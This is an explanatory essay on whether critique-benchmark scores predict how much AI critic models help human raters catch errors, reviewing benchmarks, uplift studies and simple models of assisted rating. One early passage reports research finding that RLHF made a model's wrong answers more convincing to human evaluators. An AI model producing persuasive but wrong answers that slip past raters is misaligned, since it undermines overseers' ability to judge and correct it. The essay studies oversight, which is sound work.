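# Do critique benchmark scores predict how much a critic helps human overseers?

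## Critics, raters and the question of predictive validity

A critic is a language model that writes comments pointing out errors in a piece of work, usually the output of another language model. Its comments on one answer are called a critique. Developers build critics to help raters, the people who judge model output, notice errors they would otherwise miss. But researchers mostly rank critics on critique benchmarks, which are fixed sets of answers with known flaws or labels. Each critic writes critiques of the answers, and a program, another model or a panel of annotators scores them. No rater uses the critiques to judge the answers, so only experiments with raters can show whether the critic with the best score also helps raters most.

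### Why raters need help

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a standard way of training AI assistants. Raters compare or score a model's answers, and developers train a reward model to predict those ratings, then train the assistant to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Whether an answer is true affects this process only through the raters' judgments. If raters miss a flaw in an answer, it is rewarded as much as a sound one. If the flawed answer also reads better, it scores higher, and training makes answers like it more common.

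*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) measures this effect on a question-answering task. Human evaluators misjudged 42.9% of answers before RLHF and 58.5% after it. The model had not become better at the task, but its wrong answers had become more convincing. When the researchers trained it with a reward that lacked the original reward's flaws, it misled people far less often, which suggests that those flaws caused the effect.

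The problem gets worse as the work gets longer and harder. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's plan for overseeing very capable systems, gives the example of a model that drafts legal contracts. An expert lawyer would need a very long time to verify a contract of several thousand pages, but if a second model points to a few suspect lines, the lawyer can quickly judge whether they are flawed.

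The case for critics assumes that checking a reported flaw is easier than finding it. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, call this a key assumption, and it can fail. A rater may be unable to tell whether an obscure comment is correct, in which case the critic has only replaced one hard judgement with another.

### What a critic does

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, a critic trained at OpenAI. Given a question and an answer, CriticGPT quotes passages from the answer and comments on each one.

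In one of their examples, a Python function should open a file only if it lies inside the directory /safedir. ChatGPT's solution used startswith() to test whether the file's full path begins with that name. The test looks right, but it would also accept a path such as /safedir_old/passwords, because it compares characters rather than directories. CriticGPT commented that the check is insecure because users could exploit it with similarly named directories or with symlinks (entries in a directory that point to files elsewhere). It recommended a command that compares the paths properly. A rater who had missed the bug could confirm it by trying one bad path.

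### The terms, on one small example

Suppose researchers take twenty short programs and plant one flaw in each of ten, so they know what there is to find. The other ten programs are sound. A critic reviews all twenty and writes one comment on each of sixteen programs. Eight comments point to planted flaws and eight report flaws that do not exist.

The critic's recall, the share of real flaws that it finds, is 8 out of 10, or 80%. Its precision, the share of its comments that point to a real flaw, is 8 out of 16, or 50%, because the other eight comments are false alarms. *CR-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for AI systems that review code, defines recall and precision the same way.

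The two can come far apart in real products. Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *CR-Bench-v2*, a later version of that benchmark, tested Google's commercial reviewer Gemini Code Assist. It found 8.1% of the known defects, yet 78.0% of its comments were useful. (Their usefulness rate is looser than precision, since it also credits sound suggestions that have nothing to do with the known defect.)

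A critic may also give a verdict, an overall judgement that an answer is right or wrong. Suppose the critic in the example gives a verdict of "wrong" on every program it comments on. Its sixteen comments fall on all ten flawed programs and six of the sound ones, so its verdict is correct for fourteen of the twenty programs. For two of the flawed programs, the verdict is correct even though the comment is a false alarm.

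*RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) tested how well twelve models judge hardware designs written as code. Llama 3.3 70B labelled 74% of the buggy designs as buggy but explained the actual bug in only 41%. On the same designs, the twelve models together missed 9 of 504 planted bugs and 28 of 504 natural ones, so recall on planted bugs can overstate how well a critic finds natural ones.

One rater looks for the ten planted flaws alone, and a comparable rater does so with the critic's comments in view, which is called assisted rating.

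| | Rater alone finds | Rater with the critic finds |
|---|---|---|
| 8 flaws that the critic found | 4 | 7 |
| 2 flaws that the critic missed | 1 | 0 |
| All 10 flaws | 5 | 7 |

Uplift is the rater's result with the critic minus the rater's result without it, on the same kind of items. Here it is 70% minus 50%, or 20 percentage points. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists several other, conflicting uses of the word, and notes that "uplift" suggests an improvement. The difference can also be negative, and might well be if the critic raises many false alarms.

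Uplift is also easier to achieve than complementarity. *Human-AI Collaboration with Misaligned Preferences* (2025) distinguishes uplift from complementarity, which requires a pair to outperform both the person alone and the AI alone. The pair in the table achieves uplift without complementarity, since the assisted rater finds seven flaws and the critic finds eight by itself.

The table's second row shows over-reliance, where a rater follows the assistant when it is wrong and does worse than without it. The critic's comments on those two programs pointed to the wrong place. The assisted rater looked there and found neither flaw, while the unassisted rater found one.

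In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) counted over-reliance in much this way when law students checked debt cases. They counted cases where the AI's recommendation was wrong, students without it judged correctly, and students with it went along with the error. Under-reliance is the opposite fault, where the rater rejects or ignores a correct comment. In the first row, for example, the critic reported one flaw that the assisted rater still missed. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) measure both faults by splitting items according to whether the assistant was right.

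A single uplift figure averages over items the model got right and items it got wrong, and the gains can differ between the two. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), one form of assistance raised people's accuracy by 17.4 points on items where the model was right. Where the model was wrong, the gain was 5.3 points, too small to tell from chance.

### The question, stated exactly

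Take several critics and number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. Let S(i) be the benchmark score of critic i. Let A(i) be the share of real flaws that raters catch when they see critic i's comments, and A(0) the share that comparable raters catch with no critic, on the same kind of items. The uplift of critic i is then

U(i) = A(i) − A(0).

**The question is whether ranking the critics by S also ranks them by U.**

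This is a question of predictive validity, or how well a test score forecasts the outcome that the test stands in for. An entrance exam has predictive validity if the applicants with the best marks later get the best grades. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Gevers and Daelemans (2026) examined the predictive validity of commonsense benchmarks. They compared how 23 language models ranked on four well-known benchmarks with how they ranked on eight other tasks that require the same sort of reasoning. The benchmarks predicted results consistently for only a few of the eight tasks.

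The usual measure for such a comparison is Spearman's rank correlation. It is 1 when two rankings agree completely, −1 when one reverses the other, and around 0 when they are unrelated. For n critics, with d the difference between a critic's two ranks, it equals

1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n(n² − 1)).

Suppose five critics rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 by S and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 by U. Four are one place off, so the squared differences sum to 4, and the rank correlation is 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. A buyer who chose the benchmark's top critic would still get the second-best one for their raters.

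Subtracting the baseline A(0) does not change the order of the critics, as long as the baseline is the same for all of them. The subtraction still matters because it shows whether a critic helps raters or makes them worse, and a benchmark could rank five critics perfectly even if all five made raters worse.

Answering the question requires several critics, each with a benchmark score and a measured uplift. A single critic gives no ranking, and two critics will fall in the same order on both measures half the time even if the score carries no information about uplift. With five critics, the chance that the two rankings match exactly by luck is 1 in 120.

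U is itself a proxy, since the final aim is a better-trained assistant. McAleese and colleagues wrote that the ideal evaluation would run RLHF with and without critics and compare the resulting models. They found this too expensive, so they assumed that catching more bugs leads to better training. They also noted that this might not hold, because critics could introduce consistent new biases into the ratings.

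### Three weaker claims

Three other findings are often mistaken for an answer to this question, though none of them compares a ranking of critics by S with a ranking by U. They are still useful, and a critic that failed on all three would be a poor choice.

AI critics can find many flaws on their own. McAleese and colleagues found that CriticGPT caught substantially more planted bugs than human contractors who reviewed the code themselves. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested AI reviewers on bugs from the history of real software projects, and the best reviewer identified 71.9% of them within its first five comments.

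They add that humans and the AI reviewer together would catch 82.1% of the bugs, but this does not measure uplift, because no human reviewer saw the AI's comments. Human reviewers had caught about half of the bugs before the code went in, and the AI found 64.2% of the other half. Adding these together assumes that reviewers would accept every correct AI comment and still catch every bug they caught alone. In the small example above, the same calculation gives nine flaws out of ten, but the assisted rater found seven. Yang and colleagues caution that their results measure the recovery of known bugs, not the overall usefulness of a review.

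McAleese and colleagues found that contractors preferred model-written critiques to human ones in 63% of cases on code with naturally occurring errors. Saunders and colleagues found that people rated the critiques of larger models as more helpful. But the contractors in the McAleese study had a description of the bug when they compared critiques, so they could see at once which critique had identified it. Raters at work don't know where the bug is, or whether there is one, and have to decide which comments to believe. Style also affects preferences, a weakness that McAleese and colleagues acknowledge.

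**People do better with one particular critic than without it.** This is real uplift, and of the three, it is the easiest to confuse with the full question. Saunders and colleagues had people write misleading summaries with a deliberate flaw. Other people found the intended flaw 45% of the time with a critic's help and 27% of the time without it, an uplift of 18 points. Worledge and colleagues found that their assistant raised law students' accuracy by 5.3 points. Each experiment used one assistant, so each gives only one uplift value, with no others to rank it against. Saunders and colleagues also collected helpfulness ratings for critiques from models at five levels of capability, but only the best model assisted raters, so how much the smaller ones would have helped is unknown.

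### Who acts on the scores

Developers and buyers already choose critics by score. Pereira and colleagues advise software teams to test AI reviewers against known defects before deploying them, and plan to use their benchmark for post-training, the later stage of training that shapes a model's behaviour. They also conclude that the best systems, which find about a third of the known defects, should assist human reviewers and not decide alone whether code goes in. That is sensible advice, but the systems were not assisting human reviewers in the tests that produced the score. Yang and colleagues suggest that teams with tight budgets consider cheaper models for some reviews, and report that one small model reached 78% of the best model's performance at 21% of the cost. A team that switches knows roughly how much recall it gives up, but not how much help its human reviewers lose, which could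 be more than that or almost nothing.

Scores also determine which critics human raters see. McAleese and colleagues trained versions of CriticGPT without planted bugs in the training data. Those versions did badly on automated evaluations, with GPT-4 replacing the human judges of critiques, and the researchers did not present human evaluations of them. They were probably right that these versions were worse, but their decision relied on the automated score ranking critics correctly. If such a score underrates a critic, raters never see its comments and the mistake goes unnoticed.

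## What critique benchmarks score

Critique benchmarks award points for very different things. Some check only whether the critic's verdict is correct. Others check whether a correction is right, whether the critique resembles one written by people, or whether it names a known flaw. A critic's ranking can therefore change greatly with the scoring rule.

### A correct verdict

The simplest rule ignores the comments. Lin, Gou and colleagues (2024), in *CriticBench*, collected 3,825 answers to questions from fifteen existing datasets, which cover mathematics, commonsense questions, symbolic reasoning, programming and small algorithmic chores such as counting objects. Eight language models, from GPT-4 down to small open ones, wrote the answers, and 51.63% of them are wrong. A critic reads a question and an answer and concludes "correct" or "wrong". (The benchmark in *Critique Ability of Large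 Language Models* (2023) is also called CriticBench, but it is a separate one.)

A program first labeled each answer by comparing it with the known solution or running the code against tests. GPT-4 then judged the same answers, and people settled the disagreements. This caught mistakes in both directions, including flawed answers that the program had accepted. One model calculated that two machines would need 120 minutes to make ten yo-yos, then chose option C, which was "36 minutes", the correct answer. The program accepted this, but GPT-4 and the human reviewer rejected it. Another answer, a function meant to keep words whose length is a prime number, passed every test. But it only checked for primes up to 7, so it would drop an eleven-letter word.

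The score is the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. Here both apply to verdicts of "wrong" and not to comments. With P for the share of those verdicts that are right, and R for the share of wrong answers that receive one,

F1 = 2 × P × R / (P + R).

The critic in the earlier example has a precision of 10/16 and a recall of 1, so its F1 is 77%, which is fairly high given that it marked six correct programs as wrong.

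F1 penalizes critics only lightly for objecting too much. On this benchmark, a program that printed "wrong" every time would have a P of 51.63% and an R of 100%, for an F1 of 68.1%, though a rater would learn nothing from it. In the paper's main setting, where the prompt contains worked examples, GPT-4 scored 86.0%, but the next best model, Mixtral-8×7B, scored 64.0%, which is lower than that program would score. Lin and colleagues compare the models with random guessing, which scores 50.8%, and several look competent by that standard.

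The ranking also depends on the prompt. When the prompt asked for a verdict alone, the chat version of Llama-2-7B scored 60.5% and the instruction-tuned Mixtral-8×7B scored 33.4%. With worked examples, Mixtral led by 53.7% to 42.3%. At most one of these rankings can match how much the two models would help raters. GPT-4, tested without examples, scored slightly higher when it gave only a verdict (81.6%) than when it also wrote an analysis (78.8%), so a critic can do well without writing any analysis that a rater could use.

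Lin and colleagues chose a yes-or-no measure because finer marks need either human annotators, who are expensive, or GPT-4, which makes mistakes and cannot fairly grade itself. But a yes-or-no measure can give credit for a poor critique. In a human check reported in *RealCritic* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2025), 81.3% of one model's verdicts on CriticBench's competition mathematics were right, but almost a third of those (26.0% of all critiques) came with a poor critique.

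These scores belong to models from 2023 and early 2024, so they say more about the scoring rule than about today's critics.

### A correction that comes out right

Tang and colleagues proposed judging a critique by the correction it leads to. Their critic goes through a solution step by step, stops at the first error, and rewrites the solution from there. The critic earns a point if the rewritten solution's final answer is right. A program can check this against the answer key, so scoring needs neither a human judge nor a judge model.

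In one of their examples, three people mow lawns for two hours. The solution credits two of them with two lawns each, although each would have mowed two and a half, and gets a total of nine. The critic, a model checking its own work, wrote that the three work together, so the half lawns add up. It corrected the total to ten, which is right.

The benchmark has 2,093 solutions from eight datasets. Five cover mathematics, from grade-school word problems to olympiad questions, and three contain multiple-choice questions, mostly in science. About half of the solutions are correct, so a critic that changed nothing would score about 50%. To make the cases hard, Tang and colleagues preferred wrong solutions from strong models, which contain detailed reasoning to examine, and correct solutions from weak models, which often reach the right answer through muddled steps.

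The best of six models, OpenAI's early reasoning model o1-mini, scored 65.6%. Mistral Large scored 61.0% and GPT-4o 55.1%. On the 190 graduate-level science questions, all six scored below 50%, so they spoiled correct solutions more often than they repaired incorrect ones.

This rule comes closer to measuring uplift than a verdict does, because the critique has to be used, but the critic itself uses it. A strong model can solve the problem from scratch and get the point whatever its critique contains. Tang and colleagues had people review 100 outputs to check for this risk, and in 98% of them the critique came before the correction, as required. That rules out the crudest shortcut but doesn't show that the critique produced the correction.

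The rule also gives no credit to a critic that finds the exact step where a solution fails but can't finish the problem, even though finding that step is enough for a rater who only has to accept or reject the solution. And it doesn't penalize a false alarm about a sound solution as long as the final answer stays correct.

### Agreement with feedback that people have revised

Summaries and chat replies have no answer key, so verdicts and corrections are hard to check. *CriticEval* (Lan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) addresses this with a benchmark built around reference critiques. Its nine tasks are translation, question answering, general chat, summarisation, harmless replies to risky requests, two kinds of mathematics and two kinds of programming. Critics give feedback on one answer, compare two answers, correct an answer and rate another model's feedback.

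GPT-4-turbo drafted the reference critiques, and human annotators reviewed and revised them. GPT-4-turbo then compares each critic's text with the reference and scores it from 1 to 10, with the reference fixed at 8. Critics also give the answers numerical ratings, and a second score is the Spearman rank correlation between those ratings and human ratings.

The two scores can disagree about which critic is better:

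| Critic | Written feedback, mark out of 10 | Rank correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 7.84 | 0.64 |
| InternLM2-20B | 6.03 | 0.59 |
| Claude Instant | 5.88 | 0.43 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 5.21 | 0.51 |

The judge scored Claude Instant's feedback higher than GPT-3.5-turbo's, but Claude Instant's ratings were worse. Anyone predicting uplift would first have to choose between the feedback scores and the rating scores.

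Lan and colleagues tested their judge more thoroughly than most. GPT-4-turbo's marks for feedback correlated with human marks at 0.66 with the references and 0.47 without them, while human annotators averaged 0.79. In a separate test, three people marked 450 critiques by five models. The judge reached 0.82 on corrections, against 0.87 for people, and 0.70 on comparisons, against 0.77. So the judge's marks are a decent substitute for an annotator's.

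The scoring is somewhat circular, though, because GPT-4-turbo drafted the references, acted as judge, and scored highest. Lan and colleagues concede that its drafts may have influenced the annotators on open-ended tasks such as chat. A critic that raises the same objections as GPT-4-turbo may therefore have an advantage over one that raises different ones.

### Naming the flaw that experts marked

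*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) provides better ground truth by having experts either confirm that a solution is sound or describe what is wrong with it. Its five datasets contain 1,366 questions with long solutions. The largest has 648 competition programming problems. The others cover medical exam questions (319), graduate-level science (191), a mix of law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban (113), and problems that apply theorems from mathematics, physics, engineering and finance (95).

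The flaws come from different sources. In the medical set they are GPT-4's own mistakes, and clinicians reported spending a median of 29 minutes on each question. In the programming set GPT-4 planted the bugs, and half of the programs have bugs that GPT-4 then failed to detect. In the science set GPT-4 drafted deceptive solutions, and expert validators, most with doctorates, rewrote many of them so that the errors would fool a non-expert.

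Critics receive one score for verdicts and another for naming the flaw. The second score uses only flawed solutions. A Claude Sonnet model compares the critic's explanation with the expert's and decides whether they describe the same error. On the science questions the two scores come apart:

| Critic | F1 for verdicts | Flaws named correctly | Sound solutions called flawed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 70.0% | 65.4% | 41.9% |
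| o3-mini | 69.5% | 61.8% | 44.5% |
| GPT-4o | 69.1% | 41.0% | 34.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 53.1% | 53.4% | 62.3% |

By verdicts, the first three are practically tied. But GPT-4o named the actual flaw far less often than the other two. Claude 3.5 Sonnet has the opposite profile: it named more flaws than GPT-4o did, and it also called 62.3% of the sound solutions flawed. Those false alarms don't affect its flaw-naming score, since sound solutions play no part in it. (The F1 here treats correct solutions as the class to detect, while CriticBench's F1 treats wrong ones that way, so the two numbers are not comparable.)

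As validation, Recchia and colleagues measured how well people do on some of the same tasks. A clinician working alone named the flaw in 34.4% of the flawed medical answers, compared with 66.2% for o3-mini. The clinician's low figure may partly reflect disagreement among doctors. On 97 of the 319 questions, neither of the two clinicians chose the textbook answer, and the researchers left those questions out of the scores. They also warn that the model that compares explanations may favour certain ways of describing an error.

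In one subset, GPT-4 explains programs and reaches the right verdict by faulty reasoning, and a critic or human expert has to say what is wrong with the explanation. This task is especially close to that of a rater reading a critique. The human experts matched the annotators' account in 26.4% of cases, and the best model, o3-mini, did so in 23.6%. Recchia and colleagues think that some of these cases are ambiguous even for skilled programmers, but the result still suggests that faulty reasoning is hard to notice when the verdict is right.

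### Recall of bugs that people confirmed

Yang and colleagues ran their tests on CRBugBench, a benchmark that, like CR-Bench, uses historical bugs instead of planted ones. It has 1,000 code tasks from 98 open-source projects and 800 from two large company repositories. To find bugs that human reviewers had missed, the researchers traced later bug reports back to the changes that had introduced the bugs.

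The critics are agents, models that can search the project's files and run its code. Each receives the project as it stood at the time, with no hint that there is a bug, and writes a list of comments ordered by severity. Three judge models from different companies vote on whether a comment describes the known bug. The main score is the share of tasks in which at least one of the first five comments describes the bug.

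Claude Opus 5 was the best agent, scoring 71.9%, while Claude Opus 4.6, five months earlier, scored 47.7%. Opus 5 also wrote more, leaving about six comments per review compared with about two for Opus 4.6. If only the first comment counts, the scores are roughly 42% and 36%, so most of the difference comes from later comments.

It is unclear whether those extra comments would help a rater. The limit of five is the only restraint on length, and the score doesn't penalize comments that match no known bug. Such a comment may be a false alarm or point to a real bug that nobody recorded, but a reviewer has to read it either way. Yang and colleagues don't try to separate the two cases.

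Near misses earn no credit. Six frontier models opened the file that contained the bug in 95.6% of runs, commented on that file in 80.2%, and diagnosed the bug in 56.2%. In about a quarter of runs, then, the critic pointed to the right file but gave the wrong diagnosis. A reviewer might find the bug from such a comment, or might check the false complaint, dismiss it and move on.

Scores fell by up to 25.5% on the company repositories, though Yang and colleagues do not specify whether this is a relative drop or percentage points. Only 22.8% of the bugs there were visible in the changed lines, compared with 46.1% in the open-source projects, and this difference explains about a fifth of the gap in scores. The company code was also absent from the models' training data. A buyer who reads only the public score may therefore expect too much recall on their own code, which is a separate problem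 from whether the critic helps human reviewers.

To validate the benchmark, the researchers checked 40 of the bugs and found that 37 were real defects a reviewer could have detected. They also labelled 40 reviews by hand and compared their labels with the panel's. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement. The three judge models also agreed almost perfectly with one another, at 0.95 on a related measure. The samples are small, but they support the claim that the score counts recovered bugs.

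### The share of mathematics and code

Answer keys, tests and bug reports make mathematics and code convenient for benchmark designers, and the contents of the five benchmarks reflect that.

| Benchmark | Items | Mathematics | Code | Share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CriticBench | 3,825 | 1,304 | 464 | 46% |
| RealCritic | 2,093 | 1,348 | 0 | 64% |
| CriticEval | 5,972 | 1,332 | 1,340 | 45% |
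| FindTheFlaws | 1,366 | up to 95 | 648 | 47–54% |
| CRBugBench | 1,800 | 0 | 1,800 | 100% |

Mathematics and code make up about 55% of the benchmarks' combined items, though the benchmarks count items slightly differently. CriticEval counts a task input once for each thing a critic does with it, and FindTheFlaws counts questions, some of which have several solutions.

The material is narrower than that figure suggests, because much of the remainder consists of multiple-choice science, trivia, counting exercises and grammar puzzles, which also have one right answer. Only CriticEval has a substantial amount of chat, summaries, translations and replies to risky requests, with 2,640 items, or about 18% of the total. The rankings therefore come mainly from tasks with factual errors, and may not carry over to tasks where identifying an error takes judgement.

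### Whether anyone measured uplift

None of the five papers reports, in its main text, an experiment comparing raters' judgments of answers with and without a critic's help. Their validation tests whether the labels are correct, whether a judge model agrees with people, and whether the critiques are sound. A benchmark could pass all these tests and still rank critics in an order that has little to do with how much they help human overseers.

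Lan and colleagues came closest, using models in place of raters. Each of two models, InternLM2-20B and Llama-2-70B, corrected answers using feedback from itself, the other model or the human-revised references. For both models, the feedback with the higher mark led to better corrections. On mathematics and code, InternLM2 produced a passing answer 7.2% of the time with Llama's feedback, 10.3% with its own and 50.5% with the references. Llama did so 5.3% of the time with its own feedback, 12.5% with InternLM2's and 42.3% with the references.

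One would hope to find this pattern with raters, but the evidence is thin. Most of the gain came from the references, which GPT-4-turbo drafted after seeing the correct answers to the mathematics and code tasks. A reference may therefore give away the solution. Without the references, there are only two critics to compare for each model.

Lan and colleagues also included a baseline without feedback, so we can calculate something like uplift for models. Averaged over the models they tested, a model's own feedback slightly lowered the pass rate for corrections on mathematics and code, from 14.4% with no feedback to 13.0%, while reference feedback raised it to 43.7%. On the other tasks, which were more open-ended, the model's own feedback slightly raised the judge's mark for the corrections, from 5.16 to 5.48.

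People may react to a critique differently than a model does. Recchia and colleagues designed FindTheFlaws to help study this, through experiments on whether a weaker judge, human or model, can spot errors with assistance, but they report results only for critics and experts working alone. Their programming annotators first judged each program unaided, then read one explanation arguing that it was correct and another arguing that it was not, and marked what was wrong with the explanations. Had they also judged the program a second time, the change in their accuracy would have roughly measured how much the explanations helped.

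## When a better score should help a rater, and when it need not

A critic's recall goes up with every real flaw it finds, but the critic helps a rater only when it finds a flaw the rater would have missed. Two critics with the same score can therefore help by very different amounts. Simple arithmetic shows when the critic with the higher score is not the one that helps more.

### A model of assisted rating

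A rater who works with a critique in view finds some flaws because the critic pointed them out and others without its help. So

flaws found with help = a × (flaws the critic flags) + k × (flaws the rater would find alone that the critic does not flag).

Here a is the share of true flags that the rater accepts, and k is the share of the rater's own finds that the rater still makes after seeing a critique. The value of a falls below 1 when the rater dismisses a correct comment, and k falls below 1 when the rater checks only the places the critic mentioned. In the earlier example with ten planted flaws, the rater accepted seven of the critic's eight true flags and missed the one flaw that an unassisted rater had found elsewhere, so a was 7/8 and k was 0.

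Suppose there are 100 flaws and the rater alone finds 50. Critic A flags 70 of the flaws, including 25 that the rater missed. Critic B flags 50, including 40 that the rater missed. A benchmark would score critic A 20 percentage points higher on recall, even though critic B finds more of the flaws the rater missed.

| | Critic A | Critic B |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws the critic flags | 70 | 50 |
| Rater's own finds that the critic does not flag | 5 | 40 |
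| Found with help, a = 1 and k = 1 | 75 | 90 |
| Found with help, a = 1 and k = 0.5 | 72.5 | 70 |
| Found with help, a = 1 and k = 0 | 70 | 50 |

If the rater keeps searching as thoroughly as before, critic B is better by 15 flaws. If the rater misses half of the flaws they would have found alone, critic A is slightly better. When a = 1, the ranking of the two critics switches at k = 4/7.

Rearranging the formula shows why. Call a flaw new if only the critic would find it, and a duplicate if the rater would have found it too. Then

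flaws found with help = k × (flaws the rater finds alone) + a × (new flaws) + (a − k) × (duplicates).

A new flaw adds *a* to the total, and a duplicate adds only *a* − *k*. Recall gives one point for either, so it ranks critic A, with 25 new flaws and 45 duplicates, above critic B, with 40 and 10. When *k* is 0, the rater has stopped searching altogether. Duplicates then count as much as new flaws and the benchmark's ranking is correct, but critic B's uplift is zero.

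The value of a is probably higher for duplicates than for new flaws, because raters more easily accept comments about flaws they would have noticed themselves. If the rater accepts every duplicate but only half of the new flaws, and k is 1, the total is 62.5 flaws with critic A and 70 with critic B, so critic B's lead shrinks from 15 flaws to 7.5.

Both a and k describe the rater, so a benchmark without raters can't measure them. Studies suggest that k can be well below 1. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) gave developers an automated review that contained 42% of the planted issues on average. Those developers reported a median of 50% of the issues, the same as developers without the review. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) saw a similar loss in an observational comparison. On questions that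 the model got wrong, three-person groups were 20.6% accurate when raters saw the model's candidate answers, compared with 36.7% when they didn't.

The timing of the help also matters. Radiology software can mark suspicious areas on a mammogram, and *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection* suggests that these marks draw the search towards the marked areas and away from others. In *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, people missed fewer cancers overall when they searched the image before seeing the marks, though they missed slightly more of the cancers that the software had marked correctly. In the model's terms, k went up and a went down. The software was the same under both procedures, so its benchmark score would have been the same too.

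### How much critics and people overlap

Critic B is unusual because it finds half of all flaws but few of the half that the rater finds. Yang and colleagues' benchmark allows a rough check of whether real critics are like that, because human reviewers caught only half of its open-source bugs. For each of the ten models tested, between 55% and 65% of the bugs named in its first five comments were ones that reviewers had caught. That is close to critic A's 64% and far from critic B's 20%.

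Small reversals do happen. Claude Opus 4.8 found 58.3% of all the bugs and GPT-5.6 Sol found 57.3%. But of the bugs that reviewers had missed, Sol found 49.0% and Opus 4.8 found 46.6%. With a and k both at 1, reviewers would catch 74.5% of the bugs with Sol and 73.3% with Opus 4.8. Sol's lead on the missed bugs is 12 out of 500, so it could easily be noise.

The ten models form 45 pairs. The model with the higher overall recall finds fewer of the missed bugs in only four of them. In the other 41, no value of k between 0 and a would reverse the order. The rank correlation between overall recall and recall on missed bugs is 0.91. This result assumes that reviewers would treat all ten models alike and leaves out false alarms, but it is encouraging for anyone who chooses a critic by its score.

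Overlap also seems to stay steady as critics get better. Paina, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *PROBE*, had ten models audit 20 code projects and compared their findings with the 2,457 bugs that maintainers fixed over the next 18 months. When they raised the reasoning effort of GPT-5.6 Luna from the lowest setting to the highest, its findings rose from 2,027 to 6,636 and its recall from 5.3% to 17.3%, but the share of its findings that matched a maintainer's fix stayed between 6.5% and 7.1%. That share is low partly because maintainers fix only some of a project's bugs, and a panel of models confirmed 84% of the unmatched findings as real. The bugs that maintainers fix in 18 months also differ from those a reviewer would spot in an afternoon, so the steadiness of the share is more informative than its level.

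Critics resemble each other more than they resemble people. In the same experiment, other models found 87% of the reference bugs that Luna found in all nine runs, but 5% of those it never found. Shi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.60 between the errors of Claude Sonnet and Gemini, and 0.41 between those of people and models. If critics mostly find the same flaws, a better critic finds roughly what a weaker one does plus others, so a reversal like that of critics A and B is unlikely.

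*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives a theoretical reason for the steadiness. In its model, a person and an AI each hold some clues from a common pool, and the overlap λ is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has. If the AI improves by collecting more clues at random from the same pool, λ hardly changes. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues prove that with λ fixed, a stronger AI always adds more for a person who weighs the evidence perfectly. The assumption of a fixed λ fails if a critic gains access to a new kind of evidence, such as the results of running the code.

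Amin and colleagues also model correlation neglect, where a person takes the AI's agreement as independent confirmation even though both relied on the same clues. In that case, a weak AI makes the person less accurate if λ is above one half. Suppose λ is 0.67 and the person's evidence and the background knowledge each have a strength of 1, where strength is the inverse of the error variance. By their formula, the person's expected squared error is 0.500 alone, 0.511 with an AI of strength 0.3, and 0.482 with an AI of strength 1. Any AI stronger than 0.68 helps, and above that point a stronger AI always helps more. So in this example, ranking AIs by strength gives the wrong order only among those too weak to help.

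A score can also undervalue an AI. Amin and colleagues imagine a disease that affects one person in a thousand, and a doctor and an AI who each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. Without the other's result, a flag from either one means a 6.5% chance of disease. That may be too low to justify treatment, so each seems nearly useless alone. If their errors are independent and both raise a flag, the chance is 83.1%.

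Overlap probably varies more between kinds of work than between critics. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020) reports smaller gains from AI assistance on a task involving book reviews, where the AI's errors correlated most with people's. A critic's scores on two kinds of work may therefore be a poor guide to which kind it helps people with more.

Only an experiment that holds accuracy fixed can isolate the effect of overlap. In *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) had 421 people estimate house prices, first alone and then with a prediction from one of two models. The models were about equally accurate, with average errors of 14.3% and 14.5%, but one used two features of the houses that participants could not interpret because the researchers had disguised their names and values. The researchers estimated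 that this model could add more than twice as much as the other to what people already knew. It reduced people's error by 6.24 percentage points, compared with 5.96 for the other model, though the uncertainty intervals overlap slightly. The gap was wider, 6.94 points versus 5.31, when the screen also highlighted the features where the model had something to add.

So overlap mattered in the expected direction, but much less than it could have. A price estimate is also easier to use than a critique, because people can shift their own estimates towards it without understanding it.

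### What false alarms cost

The model above counts flaws and ignores the time that raters spend on wrong comments. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe the code reviewer that OpenAI trained for its coding models, and give a formula for the value of showing a comment:

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm.

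Suppose catching a flaw saves 60 minutes, checking a comment takes 5 minutes, and a false alarm wastes another 20. Then a comment is worth showing if it has more than a 31% chance of being correct.

Suppose two critics review code that contains ten flaws. Each correct comment saves the rater 60 minutes, every comment takes up 5 minutes, and each incorrect one takes up another 20. A talkative critic writes twenty comments, of which eight are correct, and saves 8 × 60 − 20 × 5 − 12 × 20 = 140 minutes. A selective critic writes six comments, of which five are correct, and saves 5 × 60 − 6 × 5 − 1 × 20 = 250 minutes. A benchmark that scores recall would rank the talkative critic first, at 80% against 50%. A benchmark that scores F1 would rank the selective critic first, at 62.5% against 53.3%.

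The better choice also depends on how serious the flaws are. If a missed flaw takes more than about 97 minutes to clean up, the talkative critic is better. For a security hole that would take ten hours to clean up, its comments save a net 4,460 minutes, compared with 2,950 for the selective critic's. No benchmark can rank the two critics for every buyer, but one that reports precision and recall separately lets buyers compare them using their own time estimates.

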